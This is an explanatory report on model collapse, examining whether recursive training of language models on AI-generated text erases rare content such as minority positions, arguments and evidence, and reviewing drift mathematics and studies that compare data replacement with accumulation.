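# Loss of minority views under recursive training on AI-generated text

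## Minority views as rare text in a training corpus

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to produce text from very large collections of writing, most of it scraped from the web. People wrote nearly all of this text until recently, but models now write part of it, and some developers also generate text specifically for training. Recursive training means training a model on text that includes the output of earlier models, over several rounds. Since 2023, researchers have found that under some conditions recursive training removes rare content first. This finding matters beyond engineering if minority views are rare in the same sense. Here, a minority view means a position that few people hold or state, along with the arguments and evidence they give for it.

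### From text to probabilities and back

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. It does this by assigning a probability to every word that could come next. In the book's example, a toy model with only four words to choose from is given the phrase "So long and thanks for" and assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

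A model learns its probabilities in training. At each position in the text, it computes probabilities for the next word, and the training procedure compares them with the word that actually follows. The error at that position, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that word. The loss is near zero when that probability is near one, and it grows large as the probability approaches zero. The procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average loss, which is lowest when the probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If "all" follows the phrase in 44 cases out of 100, the best probability the model can give it is 0.44.

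A language model gives each document a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. A view's share of the model's output is the total probability of all documents that state the view. Its share of a collection of documents is the fraction that state it. If a model had learned its training text perfectly, every view would have the same share of the model's output as it had of that text.

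A program generates text by sampling, which means picking the next word at random in proportion to the probabilities, appending it, and repeating. Most picks are common words, but every distribution over words has a tail of rare ones. Jurafsky and Martin point out that although each tail word is improbable, together they are probable enough that plain random sampling keeps producing odd sentences. Engineers therefore often lower a setting called the temperature, which makes likely words more likely and unlikely words less likely. At a temperature of 1, the toy probabilities above are unchanged. At 0.5, "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 and "that" falls from 0.08 to 0.02. At 0.1, "all" has 0.95, "the" has 0.05, and the other two words round to 0.00. The training text is the same in each case. In this report, sharpening means any systematic tendency of a model to give common content a larger share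 of its output than it had in the training text.

### A pool of one million documents

The running example is a pool that holds one million documents on a disputed question, all written by people. A pool is the collection of documents on which a developer trains a model in a given round. Of the million documents, 1,000 (0.1%) argue a minority position, and 3 contain the only report of a certain piece of evidence for it. In each round, the developer trains a model on the pool, generates text from the model and puts that text into the pool. Under replacement, the harshest version, the new synthetic text replaces everything already in the pool. Under accumulation, the pool keeps all earlier text, including the human originals.

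Suppose generated text replaces the old corpus, the model has learned the shares perfectly, and it generates a new pool of one million documents. The expected number that argue the minority position is 1,000, and the actual count will typically differ from that by about 32. The expected number that report the evidence is 3, and about 5% of such pools will contain none. If the developer generates only 100,000 documents, the expected counts fall to 100 and 0.3, and about 74% of pools will lack the evidence. These changes in share come only from random sampling variation, which is called drift. A share above zero can drift up or down, but once it reaches zero it cannot recover, because the next model has no example to learn from.

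Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how long an item lasts in the simplest case, in which each round replaces the last and the model's probabilities are just the observed frequencies. An item that occurs λ times in the original text is still present after *k* rounds with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−λ/*k*), so the time to lose it grows roughly in proportion to its original count. In the example, their formulas give the evidence, which appears in 3 documents, a 60% chance of vanishing within ten rounds. The position, which appears in 1,000, has less than one chance in 20,000 of vanishing within a hundred. Suresh and colleagues find their result mildly reassuring because relatively frequent words and phrases would last through very many rounds. This is fair for the position, but the reassurance does not extend to the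 evidence.

Sharpening can greatly reduce the minority side's share of generated text. Suppose, artificially, that a single word determines whether a document takes the majority or the minority side, with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001. A temperature of 0.5 squares the two probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, which leaves the minority side with about one in a million. After a single round, a new pool of a million documents would be expected to hold about one document for the minority position instead of 1,000. Real documents spread such a choice over many words, so the example shows the direction of the effect but little about its size. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes how low-temperature sampling prunes the tail from the generated text, which the next model then learns from.

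In the example, a minority position, the arguments for it and the evidence behind it can be lost separately. A position is usually short, often just a denial of what most people believe, and documents that reject it have to state it. It can therefore stay in the pool after the documents defending it are gone. An unusual argument for the position is easier to lose. It takes several steps, only some of the 1,000 documents will contain it, and a generated document can keep the conclusion but substitute a more familiar argument. That substitution would not change the count of documents supporting the position. Evidence is harder to recover than an argument because somebody had to observe it. A good reasoner might reconstruct a lost argument from the position and general knowledge, but could not derive a measurement reported in only three documents from the other 999,997.

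The number of items assigned to a category can hold steady while its most typical members become rarer. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained image generators for six rounds on mixtures of real and synthetic pictures of clothing and accessories, with random noise added to some of the synthetic ones. After the sixth round, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The bag category was loose enough that the noise caused other items to be counted as bags, while it also made the real bags less typical. Noisy pictures of bags differ from essays on a disputed question, but a count of documents labelled "minority position" could mislead in the same way.

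### What "model collapse" has meant

Most research on these effects uses the term "model collapse", which comes from *The Curse of Recursion*, a preprint by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2023). The first version used the term "model dementia", which the authors dropped after readers objected that it trivialised a medical condition. They took the new name from "mode collapse", a fault in which an older kind of image generator ends up producing only a few different pictures. They define model collapse as a degenerative process in which generated data pollute the training set of the next generation of models, which then "mis-perceive reality".

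They distinguish two stages of model collapse. In early collapse, a model begins to lose information about the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, it merges the original distribution's modes (the separate clusters in the data) and converges on a distribution that hardly resembles the original and often has very little variety. The team's later paper in *Nature*, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), keeps the two stages but no longer includes the merging of modes in its definition of late collapse. It reports experiments with a small language model alongside the theory. In the pool of one million, early collapse would remove the evidence and perhaps the unusual argument, but a reader of typical output would notice nothing. By late collapse, the output would no longer divide into recognisable positions.

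As a rule of thumb for the early stage, both papers say that content with a probability below 1/*M* has an expected count of less than one in a sample of *M* items, and in practice information about it gets lost. The evidence, at three in a million, falls below this threshold in any sample smaller than about 333,000 documents, while the position does so only in samples smaller than 1,000. The *Nature* paper adds in its discussion that low-probability events are often relevant to marginalised groups, so how well a model represents them affects its fairness. Its experiments did not measure groups or opinions.

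Later authors used the term for many other things. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions, sometimes several in one paper. Three of the definitions concern population risk, which is the expected loss over all real data. The table lists all eight and the result of applying each to the same example. In this example, a program fits a linear regression to data, generates new data from the fitted line plus random noise, and fits again, either to all the data so far or to only the newest.

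| No. | What counts as model collapse | Collapse under accumulation? | Collapse under replacement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Population risk rises catastrophically | No | Yes |
| 2 | Population risk rises at all, compared with training on real data alone | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Population risk grows without bound over the rounds | No | Yes |
| 4 | The variance of the output shrinks towards zero | No | No |
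| 5 | The scaling law changes, i.e. the relation between amount of data and performance | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Whole modes of the real data disappear or blur together | No | No |
| 7 | Real tail data disappear | No | No |
| 8 | Output appears that the real data do not support | No | No |

Competent readers can disagree about the result in the accumulation column because they define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved that with accumulation the error levels off at π²/6, or about 1.64, times that of the first model. This counts as collapse under definition 2 but not under definition 3. Schaeffer and colleagues report such a disagreement about a generator of face images, whose error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues read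 the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids it.

The seventh row, where both answers are "no", is more informative about minority views, but those answers don't show that tails survive. The regression reuses the same inputs in every round and adds fresh noise of the same size, so it has no equivalent of a rare document that could go missing. A proof about this case can settle whether average error stays bounded, but not what happens to the 3 documents or the 1,000.

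Average error is a poor way to detect whether minority views have disappeared. Suppose a corpus contains a million documents of equal length and equal initial loss. If a model's loss on 1,000 minority documents rose by half, its average loss would rise by 0.05%. If its loss on only 3 documents doubled, the average would rise by 0.0003%, too little to notice. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) argues more generally that definitions based on risk tend to obscure changes in the shape of the distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a better measure, tail risk, which is the expected loss on rare data only. Fluent output doesn't show that minority views have survived either. *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* (Keisha, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a stage of recursive training at which factual accuracy deteriorates while the prose stays fluent.

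Definition 7 is therefore the relevant one, and from here on "tail loss" means the disappearance of rare content from a model's output or from the pool. Definition 6 comes close, since 1,000 documents with their own vocabulary might form a small mode, but three documents hardly could. Definition 4 is far too strict, because a model can lose many rare views and still produce varied text. Definition 8 doesn't fit because it concerns content that enters the output, and the worry here is that minority views will disappear from it. A neural language model never gives any text a probability of exactly zero, so "disappearance" from its output has to mean that the content has become so improbable that no realistic amount of sampling will produce it.

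The literature has not settled on this usage or any other. *Context Collapse* (2026) notes the eight definitions but uses the third and fourth, so its results may not concern tails. Schaeffer and colleagues think the popular picture of useless future models rests on unrealistic assumptions, but they too expect some real tail data to be lost, though they say it is unclear how much or how quickly.

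Researchers disagree about when the loss happens and whether anything stops it. Shumailov and colleagues hold that recursive training removes rare content first, which would put minority views among the earliest losses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues hold that the damage comes from discarding human text, and that models do not collapse if synthetic text is added to the original human text instead of replacing it. A third view is that the narrowing does not require recursion, because a single model trained on human text already overrepresents common views.

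## The case that rare views disappear first

Rare views are said to disappear first because they start closest to a zero share, and a view that reaches zero does not return. Yarin Gal, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, told the computing magazine Communications of the ACM what happens to content that a generated batch misses by chance: "Once you don't sample, then they disappear." The argument does not depend on prejudice, filtering or a commercial motive. It would hold even if a model gave every view a probability equal to its share of the training data, so a fairer model would not solve the problem. Proponents add that real training introduces errors beyond chance, and that the loss will first reach people whose language or outlook is already scarce in the data.

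### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues attribute model collapse to three errors that compound from round to round. The main one is drift, which they call statistical approximation error. It arises because every sample is finite, and it would disappear if the sample were infinitely large.

Functional expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the distribution it is supposed to learn. The paper's example is a program that fits a single bell curve to data with two separate clusters. No amount of data will make the curve fit. If one cluster is far smaller than the other, the curve centers near the larger one, and the smaller one falls in its tail. On its own, this error would cause damage only in the first round, because after that the data already have a shape the model can represent. Functional approximation error comes from the learning procedure, such as a bias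 in how training adjusts the model's internal numbers. It would remain even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model.

In the pool of one million documents, the sample could miss the minority's evidence, a small model could fail to distinguish the 1,000 minority documents from the majority's, and training could give the minority position less weight than its share warrants. Shumailov and colleagues doubt that more flexible models would simply solve the problem, because extra flexibility can cancel out sampling noise or compound it.

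Their theorem in *Nature* concerns a program that fits a bell curve to a sample, draws a new sample of the same size from the fitted curve, and repeats. As the rounds continue, the fitted curve's variance shrinks to zero, while its expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues object to what readers conclude from the growing distance. They split the distance into a part that comes from the averages of the two distributions and a part that comes from their spreads, and only the first part grows without limit. It grows because the centre of the fitted curve drifts at random, which is unrelated to the loss of tails.

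The objection is correct, but it only slightly weakens the case for tail loss. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that in this model the variance collapses and the tails vanish, which is the part of the theorem relevant to rare views. A bigger problem is that the collapse can be very slow. Suresh and colleagues found that the number of rounds it takes is roughly proportional to the sample size, so with a million data points per round, it would take something like a million rounds.

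### The OPT-125M experiment

Shumailov and colleagues also ran the loop on text, using OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta with 125 million adjustable numbers. They took the already trained model and fine-tuned it (continued its training) on wikitext2, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced a synthetic dataset as large as the original, on which they fine-tuned the next model. They continued for nine rounds and repeated the whole series five times.

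Shumailov and colleagues measured the result by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 34 means that the model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125M scored 115 on the Wikipedia text before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles. When later rounds kept none of the original text, the models still learned part of the task but lost "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". When each round included a random 10% of the original text, they saw only minor degradation. However, the models trained without original text made five passes over the data and those trained with it made ten, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the retained text.

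The team got better evidence about rare content by having the first model, which was trained on real articles, score the passages that later models wrote. Over the rounds, the first model rated more and more of those passages as highly probable, as one would expect if rare content were dropping out. The later models also produced a growing number of passages that the first model would hardly ever have written. Given a prompt about the architects of medieval church towers, the ninth-round model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Repetition of this kind was common, so the team tried penalising it, and perplexity roughly doubled compared with the original.

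Schaeffer and colleagues read the experiment differently. In the preprint's version of the graph, perplexity rises, falls back and then levels off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They conclude that error did not diverge, that neither modes nor tails disappeared, and that the experiment shows collapse only in the sense that new errors appeared. They are right about divergence, but their conclusion about tails seems too generous. Average perplexity can stay stable even when much rare text is lost, and the shift towards probable passages is evidence against their conclusion.

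Another weakness of the experiment as evidence for drift is that the models wrote by beam search, which keeps the five most probable continuations at each step and discards the rest. Beam search favours common text by design, so sharpening could account for some, and perhaps most, of the narrowing. No one checked whether a particular rare statement in the articles survived the nine rounds.

### Drift as a calculation

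The effect of chance alone is easier to work out mathematically. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) derives it for a model that generates each item independently, with a probability equal to the item's frequency in the current pool. Riis's items are words, but the theorem also applies to whole documents if the model draws each one as a single item.

Let *p* be the minority position's share of the pool and *M* the number of documents the model generates to replace the pool. Each new document supports the position with probability *p*. The number that do follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *M* tosses of a weighted coin, with mean *Mp* and variance *Mp*(1 − *p*). Dividing by *M* gives the position's new share, whose expected value is still *p* and whose variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*M*. Each document has probability 1 − *p* of not supporting the position,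 so the probability that none of the *M* documents supports it is (1 − *p*)^*M*.

For a rare item, that last expression is very nearly exp(−*Mp*), where *Mp* is the expected number of copies of the item in the new pool. The immediate danger to a view therefore depends on how many documents state it, and its percentage of the pool matters only because it helps determine that number.

A minority position can be almost certain to disappear even though its expected share stays constant, because that share is an average over all possible outcomes. Riis proves that an item's count eventually reaches either zero or *M* and stays there. Since the expected count never changes, an item that begins with *k* copies must end at *M* with probability *k*/*M* and at zero with probability 1 − *k*/*M*. The minority position begins with 1,000 documents in a million, so its chance of eventual loss is 99.9%.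 In the other 0.1% of cases, it takes over the entire pool, which keeps its average share at 0.1%.

Population geneticists have studied this process for about a century as the Wright–Fisher model. *An introduction to the mathematical structure of the Wright–Fisher model* describes each generation as drawing its copies of a gene at random, with replacement, from the previous generation's copies. If the gene has two variants, the number of copies of one follows the same binomial formula as the count of minority documents. A variant with no copies left cannot return, so geneticists call this state absorbing. In nature, mutation can bring a variant back, but the basic model omits mutation, just as Riis's model omits people who write something new. Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024) had already made the comparison for language models in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*,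 with words as the gene variants. In their experiments on image generators, though, the largest influence was a setting that trades variety for fidelity, much as temperature does in text.

Riis also considers a pool in which only a fraction of the documents is replaced each round. This changes the speed of drift but not the probability of each final outcome. An item with a single copy has about a 37% chance of vanishing in one round if the whole pool is replaced, and about a 30% chance if half is replaced. The calculation assumes that the kept half is drawn at random from the current pool, including its synthetic text, so the result does not describe a developer who permanently keeps the human originals.

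To show the process in real prose, Riis ran the loop for twelve rounds on the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin. The model picked each word according to what had followed the previous two words in the current text. Under full replacement, 47% of Doyle's vocabulary survived, 45% of Austen's and 41% of Darwin's. For three-word sequences, the figures were only 21%, 17% and 17%. A sequence survives only if all its words reappear in the right order, and an argument with several steps is fragile in the same way. When the model lost a sequence, it fell back on shorter ones, which kept the text fluent but made it more generic.

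When half the text was replaced in each round, between 81% and 84% of the vocabulary survived, far more than the theorem implies. A large part of any author's vocabulary occurs only once, and if the retained text were chosen at random, as the theorem assumes, each such word would have about an 83% chance of disappearing within twelve rounds, compared with 86% under full replacement. The most likely explanation is that the program kept much of the same original text from round to round. If so, these runs show the benefit of keeping human text more than they show drift.

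Drift also removes a mistaken claim and a correct measurement at the same rate if each appears in the same number of documents. In another test, Riis planted unusual spellings in Austen's text, and the loop removed many of them along with rare words that Austen had used correctly. Someone who thinks most rare claims are mistakes could welcome such losses, but they would include correct claims too.

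### How long the evidence and the position last

Geneticists also have a formula for the average time until a variant either takes over or disappears. Ferretti and Ribeca (2023), in *Allelic Entropy and Times until Loss or Fixation of Neutral Polymorphisms*, give a short derivation. They measure how mixed a population is by its entropy, −*M*[*p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)], which is zero when only one variant is left. As long as both variants remain, the entropy falls by an average of one half per generation, whatever the current shares are. The average time is therefore twice the starting entropy:

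−2*M*[*p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)]

For the minority position in the pool of one million, the entropy starts at about 7,907, so the average time is about 15,800 rounds. The table applies the formula to four cases under full replacement. It also gives the chance of loss in the first round and the number of rounds after which the item has disappeared in half of all series.

| Content | Pool size | Lost in the first round | Gone in half of all series | Average time to all or nothing |
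|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence in 1 document | 1,000,000 | 37% | 2 rounds | about 30 rounds |
| Evidence in 3 documents | 1,000,000 | 5% | 8 rounds | about 82 rounds |
| Position in 1,000 documents (0.1%) | 1,000,000 | practically never | about 2,900 rounds | about 15,800 rounds |
| Position in 1 document (0.1%) | 1,000 | 37% | 2 rounds | about 16 rounds |

The averages are much longer than the typical times because a few series last extremely long. The minority position takes over the pool of one million in only one series in a thousand, but a takeover needs about two million rounds, so these rare series contribute about 2,000 rounds to the average of 15,800. A position that starts in a single document is more likely than not to be gone after two rounds.

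The two rows for the position show how much the size of the pool matters. The position's share is 0.1% in both, but in the smaller pool that is only one document, so losing that document would eliminate the position. Small pools can occur even though the web is enormous. For example, a developer might generate 1,000 essays to fine-tune a model on some question, and do the same for each new model.

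All these figures are based on a pool that stays the same size. Ferretti and Ribeca prove that drift can effectively stop in an exponentially growing population, so there is some chance that both variants persist forever. If each round's pool were twice as large as the last but still consisted entirely of new synthetic text, evidence in 3 documents would have an expected 6 copies in the next pool and 12 in the one after. The chance that drift ever eliminates it would be about 0.8%, whereas in a pool of constant size its loss is almost certain. Training sets have grown quickly. Schaeffer and colleagues note that Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for its first Llama model, 2 trillion for the second and 15 trillion for the third.

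Real models also depart from the assumption that output shares equal training shares. Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption by forecasting the risk that their loops of noisy clothing pictures would lose the most typical members of a rare category. Forecasts that copied the training shares missed the observed risk by an average of 10.8 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for forecasts based on how the generator had responded in single rounds. For text, the most important departure is probably sharpening, which can remove a position much faster than chance would.

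Drift therefore seriously threatens evidence that appears in a handful of documents, and almost any minority content in a small pool, but it only negligibly threatens a position that a thousand documents state in a large pool. No developer will train 2,900 successive models, each entirely on the output of the last, so anyone worried about losing a widely stated minority position needs to identify a cause other than drift. Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar point about total collapse, in which a single outcome remains. In the simplest model, the expected time to total collapse is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its entropy. They calculate that with all public text, humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the onset.

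### Communities with little text

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, reply that many communities do not have abundant text to protect them. The title borrows a phrase from a 2021 critique that likened language models to parrots because they repeat frequent patterns without understanding them. Jarvis and colleagues argue that model collapse will affect low-resource communities first and most severely. These are groups with relatively little text in the datasets, or too little money and computing power to collect text and train large models themselves.

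Jarvis and colleagues argue that minority languages, dialects and the viewpoints of marginalised groups are vulnerable partly because they are often already in the low-probability tails of the data. They also give an economic reason to expect faster losses there. How much people write on the web depends on their access to resources, but generated text is so cheap that its volume may come to depend on population instead. A poor community with many speakers could therefore end up with a higher proportion of synthetic text in its language than a rich one, even if the total amount is smaller.

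Collecting more human writing is the obvious remedy, but Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that paying people conservative wages to produce the text in a training set would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. Filtering out synthetic text could also backfire, because automatic detectors may mistake unusual human language for machine output. They cite an earlier kind of filter, used by the makers of one popular web corpus, that discarded any page containing one of about 400 offensive words and so also removed writing by groups that had reclaimed such words. Some communities might also publish synthetic text in their own language to remain visible in the combined data, which would damage the record they were trying to preserve.

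Their own experimental evidence is slight, and they call it preliminary. They measured the perplexity that GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, assigned to sentences in several languages written in the Latin alphabet. English and French had lower perplexity than Indonesian and Albanian, which they take as a sign that Indonesian and Albanian lie nearer the tail. When they mixed in a few thousand sentences generated by the model, the distributions moved towards lower perplexity and began to overlap. But a model usually assigns high probability to its own sentences, so much of this movement would occur whatever happened to rare content. The distributions for Swedish and Polish moved the most, and neither is an obvious example of a language short of text.

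Jarvis and colleagues concede that models stabilise after a number of rounds in some studies, and that the most extreme results come from rather small datasets. They allow that collapse may be a symptom of the resource gap between communities rather than a separate cause of harm. They think well-resourced languages might even fare worse at first if synthetic text spread evenly across languages. They also discuss research on iterated learning, in which people learn an artificial language from the previous learner's output. The language becomes more regular and easier to learn. By analogy, models trained in a loop might lose false claims, since there are many ways to be wrong and no single error need dominate. But the languages in this research can also lose expressive power unless something reintroduces what the learners have forgotten.

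Drift is less likely to eliminate minority languages, because people usually tell a model which language to write in. A model that receives a request in Albanian does not pick a language at random from its training mix, so Albanian cannot drop out of the output by chance. Something similar holds for views that users ask for by name. But drift can still remove arguments or measurements that nobody knows to request, and it can still narrow the range of things a model says in Albanian.

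Jarvis and colleagues have the stronger argument about the size of the pool. The estimate of trillions of models assumes a pool of nearly all public text, but a question debated only in a small language may appear in just a few dozen documents. This doesn't show how often such material is actually disappearing. Sanmi Koyejo, one of Schaeffer's co-authors, told Communications of the ACM that minorities could vanish along with the tails, but that the issue "has not been well studied". Diyi Yang, a colleague at Stanford, attributed the lack of study partly to secrecy about how large models are trained.

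## The case that retained human text prevents the loss

Under full replacement, an item disappears permanently as soon as one batch of generated text omits it. This could not happen if the developer still had the documents that first stated it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues based their reply to the early collapse results on this point, because most of the early experiments discarded old data in every round, and developers who train on web text have little reason to do so.

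### Replacement against accumulation

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* reports experiments on small language models trained from scratch: a version of GPT-2 with 9 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 12, 42 and 125 million. The first models were trained on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of very simple children's stories. After each round, the latest model generated a new dataset as large as the original. The next model was then trained from scratch, in one series on the new dataset alone (replacement) and in the other on all the datasets so far, including the original (accumulation).

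The loss on held-out stories rose from round to round at every model size when new synthetic text replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the new text was added to it. Both patterns held at temperatures of 1.0 and 0.3, although with replacement the loss rose faster at 0.3. Accumulation also gives later models more training text, so a control used a dataset that grew just as fast but contained only synthetic text. The loss still rose, but more slowly than with replacement. Part of the benefit therefore comes from having more data, and the rest from keeping the original text.

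GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the language experiment involved no human text. It is evidence for keeping the original data, whether or not people wrote it. It is also weak evidence about the tails of the distribution, because stories for small children contain few minority positions, and average loss would barely change if those positions disappeared.

The team's experiment with images is more informative about tails. They trained a generator on CelebA, a dataset of 200,000 photographs of faces, and replacement eventually reduced its output to variations on a single face. With accumulation, the error grew much more slowly, and the faces still differed in major respects such as gender. But Gerstgrasser and colleagues report that the generator no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses and accessories. They based this on sample images, not counts, but it looks like tail loss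 even though the training set still contained every original photograph.

Their proof concerns repeated linear regression, in which each round adds fresh noise to the data. With replacement, each round's noise adds in full to the noise of earlier rounds, so after *n* rounds the expected error is *n* times the first model's. With accumulation, the data from round *i* make up only 1/*i* of the training set. Their noise moves the fitted line by 1/*i* as much, and because the error is squared, it contributes 1/*i*² as much error. The total after *n* rounds is the first model's error multiplied by

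1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

This sum never exceeds π²/6. If the dataset grows at the same rate but is entirely synthetic, the terms become 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows slowly but without limit. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times the original if each round's data replaces the previous data, about 5.2 times if the dataset grows but is entirely synthetic, and 1.63 times if new data is added to the old.

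### How developers train large models

Whether these results are reassuring depends on which set-up resembles real training. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that research on collapse should match five trends in the pre-training of leading models, the long first stage of training on web-scale text. Developers train each new model with more computing power, more data, and better data as their filters improve. Synthetic text accumulates alongside human text, and the human proportion of the total falls. Replacing earlier data with synthetic text violates the fourth trend because, as they put it, when a model finishes training, "the entire internet is not deleted".

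This is a good argument against forecasts of useless future models, at least for pre-training. It is weaker for later stages, when a developer may generate a few thousand examples with the current model, use them once and generate a fresh set for the next model. Schaeffer and colleagues focused on pre-training, partly because mistakes there are expensive, and they acknowledge that a critic could consider other settings important.

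Two of the conditions in this case, better filtering and accumulation, can also conflict. Better filters raise the average quality of a dataset but can remove documents that accumulation would have kept. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* examines a loop that keeps only the samples closest to some target. Diversity collapsed under accumulation as well as under replacement. With accumulation, it fell quickly at first and then ever more slowly, but still tended towards zero. The proposed explanation is that a filter with a narrow set of reference examples selects what looks good by those examples, and so removes the tail of the distribution faster.

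*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) describes a related failure in a regression program that first discards input variables that seem irrelevant and then fits a model to the rest. If screening drops a variable with a real but weak effect, the loss occurs before fitting starts, and the proof of bounded error applies only to the remaining variables. Similarly, a quality filter that wrongly rates unusual arguments as bad would remove them from a corpus before training. Retained human text can protect a minority view only if the text expressing that view passes the filter.

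Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that accumulation protects tails, and they forecast that some tail data and some modes will be lost under the conditions they consider realistic. They expect subgroups to bear much of the harm. They also note that, to their knowledge, nobody had connected the choice between replacement and accumulation to any measure of collapse other than average error. The evidence for accumulation was therefore strongest on average error, which rare views hardly affect.

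### Proofs for more general models

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, later asked whether the bound for regression also holds for maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the model that makes the observed data most probable. Training a language model to lower its average loss does roughly the same thing. The pool starts with *n* real samples, and each round adds *n* samples from the latest model. If small changes in the model's parameters produce only small changes in its output, and some other standard conditions hold, the latest model's distance from the truth stays at around 1/√*n*, even as the real fraction of the pool approaches zero.

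Barzilai and Shamir also proved that accumulation alone is not enough. They constructed a family of models that learn well from real data, but in which a single stray sample can change the fit drastically. The first model is nearly perfect, but it gives a tiny probability to a region with no real data, and there is a fixed chance that one of its samples lands there. The second model then puts a large spike of probability around that sample, although half its training data are real. They call the construction artificial and think such failures probably require this extreme sensitivity. The failure also introduces false content rather than removing rare content.

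For rare views, the size of the permitted error matters more than these exceptions. One form of the guarantee limits the total variation distance between the model and the true distribution, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of documents. The limit is 1/√*n* multiplied by the theorem's constants, and with a million documents per round, 1/√*n* is 0.1%. A model that close to the truth could still give the minority position no probability, since the position's whole share is 0.1%. The constants are unlikely to help, because they grow when the data contain little information about some parameter, as is the case for any parameter that matters only to the three documents with the evidence.

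Average error can also be kept bounded without retaining old text. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) treats recursive training without any retained data as a random walk, in which each round moves the model's estimate a step away from the truth. Larger samples make the steps smaller, and the total error stays finite if the sample size grows faster than in proportion to the number of rounds. In the simplest case, estimating the mean of a bell curve, doubling the sample every round limits the final error to twice that of the first model. When the estimation procedure has a substantial bias, the samples must grow faster still. Sharpening is such a bias, so a developer who relied on growth alone would need faster growth than the unbiased calculation suggests.

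*From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) confirms that accumulation keeps the error bounded, but finds no extra benefit from it when each round's sample is larger than the last. Given the cost of storing everything, it suggests ordinary retraining may be preferable. This advice is reasonable if average error is the only concern, but a developer who followed it could delete the only three copies of a piece of evidence without seeing any change in that average.

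In practice, developers also train on text from one another's models. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network with an arrow from each source to each model that learns from it. They define collapse as a model's error growing without limit relative to that of a model trained on the same amount of natural data. Natural data and models that have stopped learning count as stable sources. A group of models that learn only from one another, with no path from a stable source, will collapse, and so will every model that takes text from the group, directly or through other models.

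In one of their examples, three models train on each other's output, and a fourth trains on natural data plus text from one of the three. The fourth model collapses even if natural data make up 99% of its training set, but this result concerns an unlimited number of rounds. If all the samples are of similar size, the 1% of unstable text would take something like 10,000 rounds or more to double the fourth model's error. The opposite case is more relevant to minority views. A model that trains entirely on synthetic text does not collapse if the text comes from a stable source. A frozen model is a stable source even if it never learned the rare view, so its text can lack evidence of that view.

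### One outside document per round

In the most widely publicised version of the argument, very little human text is needed. Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi found in *Lost in Retraining* (2025) that a single data point from outside the loop can prevent collapse. *Physical Review Letters* published a revised version of the preprint in May 2026. King's College London, where Roudi works, stated in its announcement, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), that one point could prevent collapse "in all cases".

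The result concerns exponential families, which are distributions completely determined by a fixed list of averages. A bell curve, for example, is determined by its mean and its average squared value. In each round, the model generates *M* samples, receives *m* more from an outside distribution, and refits itself to all of them. When *m* is zero, drift eventually leaves only a few kinds of output. When *m* is one, the model keeps changing and in many cases never gets stuck. Jangjoo and colleagues confirmed this by simulating ten two-way switches for ten million rounds, with 50 generated samples and one outside sample per round. The effect persists however large *M* becomes, even though in ordinary statistics one point among infinitely many makes no difference.

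Every round of training has to include the outside point, so the result does not mean that one human document could protect a model permanently. The claim in the preprint is also more qualified than the one in the announcement, since the benefit of outside data depends on the model and on where the data come from. The team found similar behaviour in one simple kind of neural network, but King's College London lists larger and more complex models as future work.

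The outside point preserves variety, which is different from preserving any particular view. Jangjoo and colleagues derived a formula for how often the model will be in each possible state in the long run. The frequency is proportional to exp(−2*mD*), where *D* measures how far the model is from the outside distribution. Suppose each round replaces the whole pool of one million documents with synthetic text, except for one document picked at random from the human originals. If *q* is the position's share of the originals, the formula implies that its share of the pool follows a beta distribution with parameters 2*mq* and 2*m*(1 − *q*). With *m* = 1 and *q* = 0.001, the average share is still 0.1%, but about 97% of the time the share is below one in a million, so no document states the position.

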